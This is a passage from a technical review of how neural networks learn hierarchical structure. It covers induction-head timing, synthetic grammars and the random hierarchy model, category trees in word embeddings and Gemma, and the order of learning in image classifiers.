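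These tests concern syntax and repetition, so they don't show whether a language model learns the category "animal" before "bird", or whether sentences about dogs first help and then hurt its knowledge of sparrows.

### Giving induction patterns more weight

If influence depends on timing, the same extra training should have different effects at different times. To test this, the researchers trained a 3-million-parameter transformer for 15,000 steps. In each of several further runs, they multiplied the loss on induction patterns by four for a single 500-step window. All runs used the same starting weights and data order.

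In the unmodified run, induction heads formed around step 7,000. Extra weight in the first windows, starting at steps 0 and 1,000, delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming. A window starting at step 2,000 made little difference to the timing. Windows starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000 made the heads form sooner, as early as step 5,000. By then, induction patterns in the unmodified run were already becoming more helpful to one another, so the influence measurements indicated reasonably well when the extra weight would work. But the experiment used only one set of starting weights, so it can't show how much these times would vary by chance.

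Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, found that extra weight from the start can also help. They used a transformer of about the same size and changed the weight of tokens associated with induction throughout training, with four runs for each weight. Doubling or quadrupling the weight made induction heads form sooner, and setting it to zero almost entirely prevented them from forming. The two studies are compatible if the harm in the first came from removing the extra weight after 500 steps, but chance could also explain the difference.

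In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) call the Lee study's evidence on induction heads "primarily observational", which overlooks this intervention. In their own experiments on Pythia models, removing the most influential examples while the heads were forming delayed the heads, and repeating those examples made them form earlier. The influential examples were spread evenly over the training data they examined, and examples from earlier or later steps worked just as well when inserted into the critical period. The heads continued to develop even when the model learned from only 5% of the examples in that period. They conclude that induction heads develop through steady accumulation rather than because of a few special examples at the right moment. This doesn't contradict a critical period, since they varied where the examples came from more than when the model trained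 on them.

### Other evidence on timing

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested a different method, which calculates influence by differentiating through every training update, on models that learned arithmetic from scratch. (The two studies have different first authors named Lee.) For a model with 152 million parameters, the method's predictions over windows of 100 steps had correlations between 0.86 and 0.99 with the results of retraining. Over the full run of a smaller model, the calculation produced numbers too large for the computer to store. Capping the values prevented this, but the correlations were only 0.17 and 0.22.

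Before the model could solve any test problems, worked examples were the most overrepresented kind of data among the influential examples. As it began to solve them, simple facts such as 88 × 2 = 176 took their place. Both kinds appeared among the most helpful and the most harmful examples. The rankings of individual examples had correlations of at most 0.09 with those from runs with other random seeds, but the pattern for each kind of data carried over. Measurements from one training run therefore support claims about classes of examples, such as induction patterns, better than claims about particular sentences.

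The Bayesian method is also hard to tune in large models, because there is usually no retraining experiment to check it against. For Pythia, the Lee study chose settings by how well a token's most influential neighbours predicted its class, although other settings gave similar curves. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes that samplers of this type probably give biased estimates when they use a constant step size. In a related application, *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) still chooses settings mainly by inspecting plots of the loss, and leaves open how best to tune them.

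In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) measured how far each example moves a model towards its final weights, in 18 training runs of Pythia models. Text about literature was better aligned with that direction early in training, and text about science and technology later. The early result is less certain because, in a check on a small model, their approximation had a correlation of only 0.62 with the exact value early in training, compared with 0.95 late in training. Their subject labels form a flat list, so the shift from literature to science doesn't show whether the models learned broad categories before narrow ones.

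## Synthetic grammars and hierarchies built from parts

The four-item table lists the canary's features. A network that learns from sentences gets no such list and has to work out which words are alike from the words around them. Researchers study this with synthetic grammars, which are sets of rules for generating strings of meaningless tokens. Some contain a category tree of word classes, and others contain a part hierarchy, in which tokens combine into phrases and phrases into larger units. Networks tend to learn category trees from the top down, but networks trained to predict tokens often learn part hierarchies from the bottom up.

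### Word classes that form a tree

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, trained small transformers on strings whose tokens come from four classes, always in the order M, N, P, Q. Each class has 40 tokens. N, P and Q each divide into two halves of 20, and the halves of P and Q divide again into groups of 10. A string has to stay on one branch of this tree, which allows only four patterns:

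- M N₁ P₁₁ Q₁₁
- M N₁ P₁₂ Q₁₂
- M N₂ P₂₁ Q₂₁
- M N₂ P₂₂ Q₂₂

Each pattern gives 80,000 strings. An unrelated filler token at the start or end of every string stops the model from identifying a class by its position alone.

The researchers trained one model for 150,000 steps and plotted its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the model processes any context. By step 24,000 the P tokens had separated from the Q tokens, with no visible structure inside either class. The halves had separated by step 69,000 and the groups of ten by step 134,000.

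These plots come from a single run of a model with one layer, one attention head and four numbers per token. The model may have learned the narrow classes late partly because it had so little capacity to represent them.

In a second test, on 100 models, the researchers hid the Q token and added up the probability that each model gave to the correct class at each level. The total rose first for Q, then for the correct half, then for the correct group. But this order partly results from how the totals are calculated. Every Q₁₁ token also counts towards Q₁ and Q, so the broad total can never be lower than the narrow one. A model that spread its probability evenly over all tokens would already score about 23%, 12% and 6%. A better measure would have been the share of the Q probability that went to the correct half, because that share starts at 50% regardless of the total for Q.

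A ranking from step 15,000 is more convincing. After a string of the form M N₁ P₁₁, one model's 40 most probable tokens were all Q tokens, but the four groups were mixed, with some tokens that never follow P₁₁ ranked above tokens that do. The model's predictions were in the right broad category but mixed up the groups within it, as when a network predicts that a salmon can fly.

The theory of linear networks offers a reason for the order of learning, although Wang and colleagues don't use it. M, N and P all indicate that a Q token is coming, N and P both indicate which half it belongs to, and only P indicates the group. For a linear network that predicts the Q token from these three tokens, the squared singular values for the average, the split into halves and the split into groups are therefore in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. The pairing of P tokens with Q tokens can't explain the order by itself,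 because all three singular values are equal in that table. The sequence of M, N and P doesn't affect this calculation, and the researchers found the same pattern in all six sequences, though they measured it with the flawed totals.

### Learning about combinations of tokens

Unlike a word class, which is a property of single tokens, the meaning of a phrase can depend on how its words are arranged. *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses strings of seven tokens, many of which contain one of two combinations, BAA or ABA. Strings with BAA also contain a token from class M elsewhere, and strings with ABA contain one from class N. (These classes are unrelated to M and N in the earlier grammar.) Both combinations contain two A tokens and one B token, so a model can't distinguish M from N by counting which tokens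 occur in the same string. Extra strings balance the data so that M and N are also independent of each other.

The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer to fill in hidden tokens. By step 4,000 its representations separated A from B, but M and N still formed one cluster. M and N had separated by step 39,200. The researchers also made a control language by replacing every BAA with ABA, which removed the difference between M and N. A model trained on that language did not separate them in 1.5 million steps.

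This one run shows both orders of learning. The model grouped M and N together before it told them apart, as in a category tree, and it learned the parts of the combinations before it learned what goes with each combination. But the two steps overlap. Across 100 models, learning about the context began as soon as the models started to detect the combinations. A smaller and a larger model gave similar results.

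The control shows that the split between M and N depends on the two combinations, but not that the model treats each combination as a unit. Under the dataset's rules, about one M in ten comes immediately before BAA, so the next token is a B. This never happens to an N. A model could therefore separate M from N by tracking pairs of tokens and the distance between them, without representing BAA. The researchers removed such neighbouring pairs from one of their tests, but not from the training data.

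### The random hierarchy model

The most thoroughly analysed part hierarchy is the random hierarchy model, which Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) introduced in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*. A class label expands into a short string of hidden symbols, each hidden symbol expands into a string of lower-level symbols, and so on down to the network's input tokens. Every symbol has several equivalent expansions, called synonyms. No two symbols share an expansion, so each string of input tokens has only one label.

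The rules for α and a in the small grammar below come from *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026), with two more symbols added to complete the grammar.

| Symbol | First expansion | Second expansion |
|---|---|---|
| α (label) | a a b | a b a |
| β (label) | b b a | a b b |
| a | 000 | 101 |
| b | 011 | 110 |

Generating an example with the label α means choosing one of α's expansions, such as a a b, and then expanding each of those symbols. One result is 101 000 110. Each label has 16 such strings. The network receives the nine digits and the label, but not the symbols a and b.

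The learner can still discover the hidden symbols by counting how often each triple occurs with each label. Two thirds of the strings that begin with 000 have the label α, as do two thirds of those that begin with 101. Strings that begin with 011 or 110 always have the label β. The statistics for 000 and 101 match because the label affects the first three digits only through the hidden symbol, and a produces both triples equally often. By grouping triples with matching statistics, the learner recovers a and b and can rewrite the nine digits as three symbols. It then repeats the procedure one level up.

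Gradient descent can do this counting. Cagnetta and colleagues showed that, in a simplified network that sees only one such group of tokens, the first training step changes the hidden representation of each group according to how often that group occurs with each label. Given enough data, synonyms receive the same change.

### How much data the labels require

With a finite training set, the counts are noisy, and the network can't recognise synonyms until the differences between groups exceed the noise. Let $v$ be the number of symbols at each level, $m$ the number of synonyms per symbol and $L$ the number of levels. Starting from a label, $m^L$ sequences of choices determine the string at a given position, and there are $mv$ possible strings. About $m^L/(mv)$ sequences therefore lead to each string, and random variation in that number makes the string slightly more common under some labels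 than others. The relative size of these differences is $1/\sqrt{m^L/(mv)}$.

Of $P$ training examples, about $P/(n_cmv)$ have a particular label and a particular string at that position, so the relative noise is one over the square root of that number. The two are equal when

$$\sqrt{\frac{mv}{m^L}}=\sqrt{\frac{n_cmv}{P}}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad P=n_cm^L.$$

With ten labels, ten synonyms, three levels and expansions of length two, the predicted amount of training data is 10,000 examples, out of 100 million possible strings. Convolutional networks needed about the predicted amount when they had one more layer than the tree, while networks with a single hidden layer needed a substantial fraction of all possible strings.

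To learn the task, networks need some strings to be more common under some labels than others. When the researchers chose rules that removed these differences, even deep networks performed close to chance after training on more than 90% of the possible data.

One experiment tested when a network learns each level by swapping synonyms in the input and measuring how much the network's hidden representations changed. The representations became insensitive to swaps at every level at about the same training set size. The lowest-level symbols are furthest from the label, so their link to it is the weakest and they take the most data to learn. Higher-level symbols have a stronger link to the label, but the network can't use that link until it can recognise them, so by the time it has enough data for the lowest level, it has more than enough for the rest.

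### Predicting tokens instead of labels

The order changes when the network has to predict a missing token. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, trained networks to predict the last token of a string from the others. The last token is most strongly correlated with its siblings, the tokens that come from the same hidden symbol. Its correlation with other tokens weakens as their nearest common ancestor gets higher in the tree, because more random choices of synonym separate them.

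For expansions of length $s$, correlations with tokens whose common ancestor is at level $\ell$ become detectable at about

$$P_\ell = \frac{v\,m^{2\ell-1}}{1-m/v^{s-1}}$$

examples. In one experiment, with 32 symbols, eight synonyms, three levels and expansions of length two, the formula gives about 340, 22,000 and 1.4 million. The test loss of a transformer fell in steps near these sizes. When the researchers shortened the context, the model made only the steps that the remaining tokens allowed.

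These results compare separate models trained on different amounts of data. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) followed single models during training and found the same order. At first, a transformer's last layer responded only to the token just before the hidden one. It then began to respond to higher-level symbols, one level at a time. After each step, its response barely depended on which synonym had expressed the symbol, so it was representing the symbol and not just a longer string of tokens.

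The network's architecture affects how much data it needs to learn each level. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so once it has learned to recognise a hidden symbol in one place, it can recognise that symbol everywhere. It can then compare the hidden token with whole symbols, whose correlations with it are stronger. The table gives the formulas' estimates for 32 symbols, eight synonyms and expansions of length two, in a tree with at least four levels. The last column is for a method that Korchinski and colleagues analysed, in which a network predicts its own hidden symbols instead of tokens.

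| Highest level of hidden symbols recovered | Transformer | Convolutional network | Predicting its own symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000 | 22,000 | 22,000 |
| 2 | 1.4 million | 170,000 | 22,000 |
| 3 | 89 million | 1.4 million | 22,000 |

These figures are orders of magnitude because the formulas omit constant and logarithmic factors. In the last column, the amount of data stays the same because each level gives the network new, nearby things to predict. Korchinski and colleagues proved this scaling for an algorithm that groups synonyms level by level, and confirmed it in a neural network built on the same plan.

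The random hierarchy model also makes the strong assumptions that all trees have the same shape and that all synonyms are equally common. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, let symbols expand into either two or three parts, so a network must also work out where each part begins. Their algorithm for predicting labels still infers the rules one level at a time, starting from neighbouring tokens, and its data requirements matched those of convolutional networks and transformers. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, made some expansions much more common than others. For token prediction, this changed the details of the learning curve but not its overall rate of decline.

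### Two meanings of "higher"

Bottom-up learning of part hierarchies is consistent with top-down learning of categories, because in both cases the network first learns whatever has the stronger signal. The two hierarchies differ in what "higher" means. "Animal" is higher than "canary" because it is more general, and in a regular category tree the more general distinctions have the stronger signal. A phrase is higher than a word because it has more parts, and when a network predicts tokens, the distant parts of a large unit give a weaker signal than nearby tokens.

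Signal strength alone doesn't fully explain the order in which networks learn distinctions. When the random hierarchy model is used for classification, the highest symbols have the strongest link to the label, but the network can't learn them first because it must build them from lower ones. When a network predicts its own symbols, every level needs the same amount of data, but the network still has to finish one level before it can start the next. One-hot items don't have this constraint because each item's full input, such as the canary's, is available from the start. A better rule is that a network first learns the strongest signal it can already represent.

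The rule also predicts that the stages will merge if distance hardly weakens the signal. In *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026) provide a test by training transformers on random grammars to predict the last of four tokens. A single setting in these grammars controls how many expansions each symbol commonly uses.

In dense grammars, where symbols use many expansions, the model first learned to predict the token from its sibling. With a vocabulary of 48, it then plateaued until the number of training steps had grown about a thousandfold, when it learned to use the first two tokens. Doubling the vocabulary doubles the time for the first stage and multiplies the time for the second by about eight. In sparse grammars, where each symbol uses only a few expansions, the plateau disappeared and the model learned everything in one stage,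 although the first two tokens carried more information relative to the sibling than in the dense grammar.

The formula for the random hierarchy model may explain this. If $m$ is close to 1, $m^{2\ell-1}$ hardly grows with $\ell$, so all levels become detectable at about the same time. This explanation is tentative, since Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta derived the learning times only for grammars with one level and left the second stage unexplained. But their result shows that bottom-up learning depends on the grammar, as broad-first learning depends on the table.

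The two kinds of hierarchy are easy to confuse. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) summarises work on the random hierarchy model as showing that networks learn its rules bottom-up. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) cites the same model as an example of learning "coarse, high-level structure before finer structure". If "high-level" is taken to mean larger units, that is nearly the opposite.

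In their study of nested word classes, Wang and colleagues make a similar slip by using "local" in two senses. In their grammar, a local class is a narrow one, with ten tokens. But when they conclude that language models can't begin by assembling fragments into words because such dependencies are too local to come first, "local" means close together in the text. Their experiment compared broad and narrow classes, not near and distant tokens, and the dense grammars suggest that models often do learn dependencies between nearby tokens first.

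Real text has some of the properties that the argument depends on. Cagnetta and Wyart found that correlations between characters in Shakespeare weaken steadily with distance, and that a model needs about seven times as much text to use a context twice as long. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, found a similar relationship for larger tokens in children's stories and Wikipedia articles. Both results could arise without a tree structure, since any source whose correlations fade with distance would favour short contexts. Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Tree?*, fitted tree-shaped models directly to text. These models predicted the next token about as well as large transformers, but only for contexts of up to about eight tokens.

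## Category trees in word embeddings and language models

A toy dataset's table of items and features contains a category tree by design. A program can build a similar table from ordinary text by counting which words appear near each other. If those counts also contain a category tree, a model that learns from them should come to represent it. Whether the model learns the broad distinctions first depends on how it is trained.

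### Word2vec and word co-occurrence

Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, gives each word a vector of a few hundred numbers, called its embedding. Training increases the dot product of two words' vectors when the words occur near each other in the text, and decreases it for words paired at random. Like the four-item network, the model is a linear network with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer, but it predicts neighbouring words instead of features.

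Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out which table a close approximation of word2vec learns. If $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ occur together, the table's entries are

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

An entry in the table is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance would predict, 1 if they occur together three times as often, and never more than 2. If the trained embeddings have d dimensions, they contain the d strongest patterns in this table. Because the table compares words with words, each pattern is an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue gives its strength.

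### A category tree in Wikipedia

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) looked for a category tree in this table. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that links each English noun to more general ones, such as "owl" to "bird" and "bird" to "animal". They assumed that the average entry for two words is positive, depends only on the number of links between them, and falls as that number grows.

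To check this, they counted words occurring within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia and sampled 5,000 pairs at each distance from zero to six links. The average entry fell roughly exponentially, following the curve

$$f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}.$$

By this curve, a word and its immediate parent occur together about 1.8 times as often as they would by chance, and two siblings about 1.2 times as often. Words four links apart occur together only about 1% more often than they would by chance. These are averages, and individual pairs vary a lot.

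Their main example is a tree of seven words. "Organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Unlike the four-item dataset, this tree includes the category names as items. Filling in the table from the fitted curve gives these strengths for the four strongest patterns:

| Pattern | Strength |
|---|---|
| All seven words on the same side | 3.47 |
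| Animal, bird and fish versus plant, flower and tree | 2.71 |
| Bird versus fish | 1.80 |
| Flower versus tree | 1.80 |

The other three patterns contrast different levels of the tree. The strongest of them, at 1.73, mainly contrasts "organism" with the four most specific words.

Nava and Wyart proved that the leading splits come in this broad-to-narrow order in any tree where every node above the bottom level has the same number of branches. The proof begins with symmetry. Swapping "bird" and "fish" changes none of the distances in the tree, so every other word is equally close to both. A pattern with +1 for "bird" and −1 for "fish" therefore has no net effect on the other words and is independent. Its strength is $f(0)-f(2)$, or 1.80.

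A split between only the words "animal" and "plant" would have the same strength, because those two words are also two links apart. The full animal–plant split also includes the four words below them, which raises its strength to 2.71. In a deeper tree, every broad split is likewise stronger than the narrower ones because it includes more words, as in the toy tables.

The assumption that co-occurrence falls with distance matters because Saxe and colleagues' explanation of why children say "dog" before "animal" requires birds to be less similar to fish than to trees. The Wikipedia averages don't support that explanation, though co-occurrence in an encyclopedia is a poor guide to what a child notices about animals.

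### Tests on other trees and on Gemma

The organism tree is only an illustration, since Nava and Wyart chose its words by hand-set rules. For a systematic test, they sampled WordNet for 15-word trees in which every word above the bottom level has two children. They used only words with a fairly clear single meaning. They found such trees under 21 root words and sampled up to 5,000 for each.

For each tree, they compared the strongest $k$ patterns in the actual embeddings with the $k$ patterns that the fitted curve predicts:

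$$g(k) = \frac1k\,\lVert U_k^T V_k\rVert_F^2.$$

The columns of $U_k$ and $V_k$ are the actual and predicted patterns, and the double bars with subscript $F$ mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score $g(k)$ is 1 if both sets span the same space, and $k/15$ on average if one set is random. Comparing whole sets avoids the problem that equally strong splits, such as bird–fish and flower–tree, can mix freely. To summarise a tree, Nava and Wyart added up $g(k)-k/15$ over the 15 values of $k$, which gives 0 for random patterns and 7 for a perfect match.

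The word2vec embeddings scored well above two baselines. One gave each word the vector of a random word from the whole vocabulary, and the other shuffled the vectors among the words in each tree. With smaller trees of seven words, 144 roots qualified, and most scored above the shuffled baseline. The summary score shows that the leading patterns follow the tree, but not whether every split came in its predicted place.

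Nava and Wyart then tested Gemma 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. They used its unembedding vectors, which convert the model's final internal state into a score for each possible next word. These vectors also matched the predicted patterns much better than the baselines did, although the curve came from Wikipedia counts, not Gemma. Activations from the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model matched much less well. For that test, the models received each word without a surrounding sentence.

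### Directions that change one concept at a time

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, had already found hierarchical geometry in Gemma and explained it by its use. Suppose that adding a vector $v$ to the model's final state makes it more likely to name an animal. This changes the log odds between two possible next words by

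$$v\cdot\big(g(\text{word}_1)-g(\text{word}_2)\big),$$

where $g$ is a word's unembedding vector. If $v$ represents only the concept "animal", it should not make "canary" more likely relative to "salmon". The two words must then have the same dot product with $v$, so the difference between them is at right angles to it. Park and colleagues proved that, if such vectors exist, the vector for a broad concept is at right angles to the differences between the narrower concepts within it. It is also at right angles to whatever must be added to it to get a narrower concept, such as the step from "animal" to "bird".

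This account predicts exact right angles in the ideal case, with any deviation due to imperfect training. The co-occurrence account predicts only approximate right angles, even without noise, and the same geometry in word2vec. When Nava and Wyart built embeddings from their fitted curve alone and ran Park and colleagues' test on them, the angles were close to right angles, as in Gemma. The near-right angles in Gemma therefore don't favour either account. Only the co-occurrence account predicts that broad distinctions are stronger than narrow ones.

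The angles may say little about either account. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports similar results for random collections of objects and for random, untrained unembedding vectors. Part of the reason is that Park and colleagues first rescale the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, which pushes most pairs of words towards right angles. Suppose that the vectors for canary, salmon, oak and rose are all at right angles and have length 1. The animal vector is then the average of canary and salmon. Subtracting it from canary leaves half the difference between canary and salmon, which is at right angles to the animal vector. But a meaningless category containing the canary and the oak passes the same test. (The post's own example adds the word vectors instead of averaging them, which breaks one of the relations, but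 the argument works with averages.)

Replacing the true parent with a random one doesn't answer this objection. In the same example, comparing canary with the plant vector gives a cosine of −0.58 instead of 0 only because canary isn't one of the words in the plant average. A better control assigns the vectors to the wrong words and estimates the parent and child concepts from separate samples of their words. Nava and Wyart report that the angles then move further from right angles, so the result isn't entirely automatic.

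The best evidence that Gemma represents these categories is another test by Park and colleagues. They used 593 noun categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They estimated a vector for each category from 70% of its words, then measured how far the vectors of the held-out words pointed along it, on a scale where 1 means full membership. The held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0. A meaningless category should fail this test because its held-out words have nothing in common with the rest. They also report that adding a parent vector leaves the odds between words in a child category nearly unchanged, but this follows from the dot products in the formula above, so it is not separate evidence about the model's behaviour.

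The pattern doesn't hold for every kind of concept. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) applied the right-angle test to mathematical concepts in the internal activations of two R1-Qwen language models. A right angle would give a cosine of 0, but the cosine was −0.67 to −0.68 for true parents, almost the same as the −0.70 for unrelated concepts.

Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry may be useful to a language model but doesn't arise because it is useful. Their results show that co-occurrence is sufficient to produce the geometry in word2vec, but not that it is the cause in Gemma. Training a language model on altered text would test this more directly, though the alterations might have to be extensive. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied the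 names of the months, whose embeddings form a circle. Even after they removed every sentence containing the names of two months, the circle survived in embeddings of moderate size, because many other words also vary with the season.

### From final geometry to learning order

None of these tests shows when a model learned each distinction. A network can end up with a clear tree without learning the broad distinctions first, for example when its output layer starts much larger or when it is trained with the idealised version of Muon.

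For word2vec-like models, the 2025 paper by Karkada and colleagues supplies the missing step. They replaced the word2vec loss with a simpler one that closely matches it when the embeddings are small. They also weighted the word pairs so that an error on any pair counts equally. Training then amounts to making the dot products between embeddings match the table $M$ under squared error. In suitable units of time, the strength $a$ of a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ follows

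$$\frac{da}{dt} = a(\lambda-a), \qquad t_{\text{half}} \approx \frac1\lambda\ln\frac{\lambda}{a_0},$$

where $a_0$ is its starting strength. This is the same logistic growth as in the four-item network. If a model learned only the seven words of the organism tree, starting from a strength of 0.0001, it would half-learn the common pattern at time 3.0, animal versus plant at 3.8, and bird versus fish at 5.4.

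The spectrum therefore determines the order in which the model learns patterns if the model uses this loss and weighting, starts from very small weights and is trained by gradient descent with small steps. The starting weights can be random, although the derivation for random weights leaves one step unproved. The text can have any co-occurrence statistics, as long as the patterns the model has room to learn have positive eigenvalues, which was easily true of Wikipedia.

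The equal weighting keeps the patterns independent. With general weights, Karkada and colleagues could not say which patterns the model would learn, or when. Ordinary word2vec doesn't weight pairs equally, and its patterns mixed slightly during training. The predicted growth curves still matched it well on two billion words of Wikipedia, even when it started from its usual, larger weights. The final embeddings were also similar. The simplified model solved 65.1% of a standard set of word analogies, compared with 68.0% for word2vec.

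There is a further gap between this result and the organism tree. The model learns the patterns of the whole vocabulary, which contained 10,000 words in these experiments, and not those of seven words taken out of it. The three strongest patterns that Karkada and colleagues found in Wikipedia corresponded to biography, government and geography. The animal–plant split may be spread over many such patterns, so it grows at the pace of whichever ones contain it. If $w$ is the list of values that define a split, with length 1 and zeros for all the other words, its strength at time $t$ is

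$$\sum_k a_k(t)\,(\phi_k\cdot w)^2,$$

where $\phi_k$ is the $k$-th pattern of the full vocabulary. A broad split has a larger final total than a narrow one, but it could still arrive later if the narrow split happened to lie mostly within a few very strong patterns.

Checking whether word embeddings learn broad category splits first does not require training a model. Karkada and colleagues point out that stopping a large model early is equivalent to training a smaller one to the end, because both contain only the strongest patterns. Nava and Wyart kept only the strongest patterns and found that similarity still fell with distance in WordNet, however many they kept. Partly trained embeddings should therefore already reflect the tree. But Nava and Wyart did not measure how much of each split was present for each number of patterns kept, which would show whether broad splits appear first.

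Transformers are further from the theory. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gets the same kind of growth curves for a simplified next-word predictor with squared error and small starting weights, where every context has its own vector that training can adjust freely. A transformer computes each context's vector through many layers of shared weights, so a correction for one context changes the vectors for others. Language models also normally train with cross-entropy loss and an optimiser such as Adam, and they learn from much longer contexts than pairs of words.

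The theory may still describe an early part of language models' training. These models tend to learn the statistics of word pairs before those of longer sequences, so the patterns in $M$ could shape their first representations of words. But we can't tell from Gemma's final unembeddings whether it separated animals from plants before birds from fish. That requires checkpoints saved while it was learning these distinctions.

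## The order of learning in image, speech and language models

Checkpoints let researchers test directly what a model trained on natural data learned first. The phrase "coarse before fine" could sum up the results, but it covers three separate claims. The simple-first claim is that models learn simple statistics, such as how common each word is, before complex ones, such as which word tends to follow a given phrase. The frequent-first claim is that they learn common things before rare ones, such as "dog" before "hedgehog". The broad-first claim, which the toy datasets suggest, is that they learn broad distinctions before narrow ones, such as separating animals from plants before birds from fish.

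The claims are easy to confuse because they usually agree. A broad category has more members than a narrow one, so its features appear more often, and one crude cue may be enough to recognise it. But the claims can conflict. Rumelhart's network learned that the canary has wings before it learned that the canary is yellow, although more of its training items were yellow than had wings.

### Broad and narrow classes in image networks

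Image classifiers are the nearest large-scale equivalent of the four-item network. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, takes its classes from WordNet, so each one has a place in a category tree. The network isn't given this tree, and its loss penalizes mistaking a tabby cat for a tiger as heavily as mistaking it for a teapot. Any tree the network learns therefore has to come from the photographs, whereas Rubruck and colleagues had to impose a tree of labels on their digits and small photographs.

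*Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) tabulates which classes AlexNet, a convolutional network, mistook for which others after the first, second and last epochs of training. After one epoch, the network already tended to confuse natural objects with other natural objects and artefacts with other artefacts. Subgroups appeared in the second epoch, and by the end of training most confusions were within narrow groups.

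That looks like progressive differentiation, but a network is also more likely to get the broad group right by chance. A network that guesses at random among 1,000 classes picks the correct class 0.1% of the time, but if the classes are split into two equal groups, its guess falls in the correct group about 50% of the time. As in the study of nested word classes in synthetic grammars, accuracy on the broad groups can also never be lower than accuracy on the individual classes.

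Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, controlled for this. They trained four networks on the usual 1,000 classes and assigned each prediction to one of three groups: artefacts (522 classes), animals (398) and everything else (80). They also made three random groups of the same sizes, so a tabby cat could share a group with a teapot and a volcano. Random guessing is right about 44% of the time on both the real and the random groups.

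ResNet-50, a much deeper convolutional network than AlexNet, reached 95% of its best accuracy after 6 epochs on the real groups and 64 on the random groups. The two thresholds are about equally demanding, since each requires roughly 90% of the network's total improvement over guessing. A random group has no features of its own, so the network can get it right only by recognising the individual classes. To do better on the real groups, it must have learned something that animals have in common. Accuracy also rose faster on real groups than on random ones in a smaller ResNet, a MobileNet and an image transformer, and smaller real groups tended to take longer than large ones.

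However, the network doesn't finish learning the broad distinction before it starts on the narrow ones. ResNet-50 still put about 7% of images in the wrong group after 6 epochs, compared with 2.3% by the end of training.

The random groups rule out easy scoring as the explanation, but animals and artefacts might also differ in some crude visual way, such as their usual backgrounds. The result would then support the simple-first claim as much as the broad-first one. Malashin and colleagues tested two versions of this idea. If broad groups needed only blurry, large-scale patterns, accuracy on them early in training should depend less on fine detail, but it did not. If they needed only simple features, the network's early layers should be enough to tell them apart. The researchers tested this with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's hidden activity.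 Probes on later layers were always better, for both broad groups and single classes. In contrast, *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* reports that AlexNet's early layers separated the broad groups nearly as well as its output did. The role of simple features may therefore depend on the network. A stricter test would compare broad and narrow distinctions that a simple classifier can learn equally well.

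### How the tree appears and fades

The hidden representations of image networks change in a similar order. Malashin and colleagues compared the distances between classes in ResNet-50's hidden layers with the number of links separating those classes in WordNet. In the top layers, the correlation rose quickly over the first five epochs, reached about 0.6 in the middle of training and then declined. The four-item network's tree is also clearest partway through training.

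Filus and Żarski (2025), in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, found a related rise and fall in the similarity between classes in six networks trained for 400 epochs on Mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. They compared the weights leading to each class's output unit. The weights for the most similar classes grew more alike until about epoch 15 in convolutional networks and epoch 40 in transformers, then moved apart again. Agreement with WordNet increased sharply during the first phase. This pattern would occur if a network first learned what related classes share and then what separates them, but a single score for the whole tree can't show whether the network learned the levels in the predicted order.

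Networks don't learn every broad category early. In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and scored how often it confused images with others in the same group. A score of 1 means that all confusions stay within a group, and 0 means that they are unrelated to the groups. For natural versus man-made things, the score was already fairly high after one epoch, when the network classified only 3% of images correctly. For the 20 official superclasses, it rose during training but stayed low. Some of these superclasses have odd boundaries. Mammals, for example, are divided among small mammals, medium-sized mammals, large carnivores and others. Rogers and McClelland's account predicts that a category whose members have little in common will separate late. The superclasses aren't arbitrary, though,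 since Malashin and colleagues found that a smaller ResNet learned them faster than random ones.

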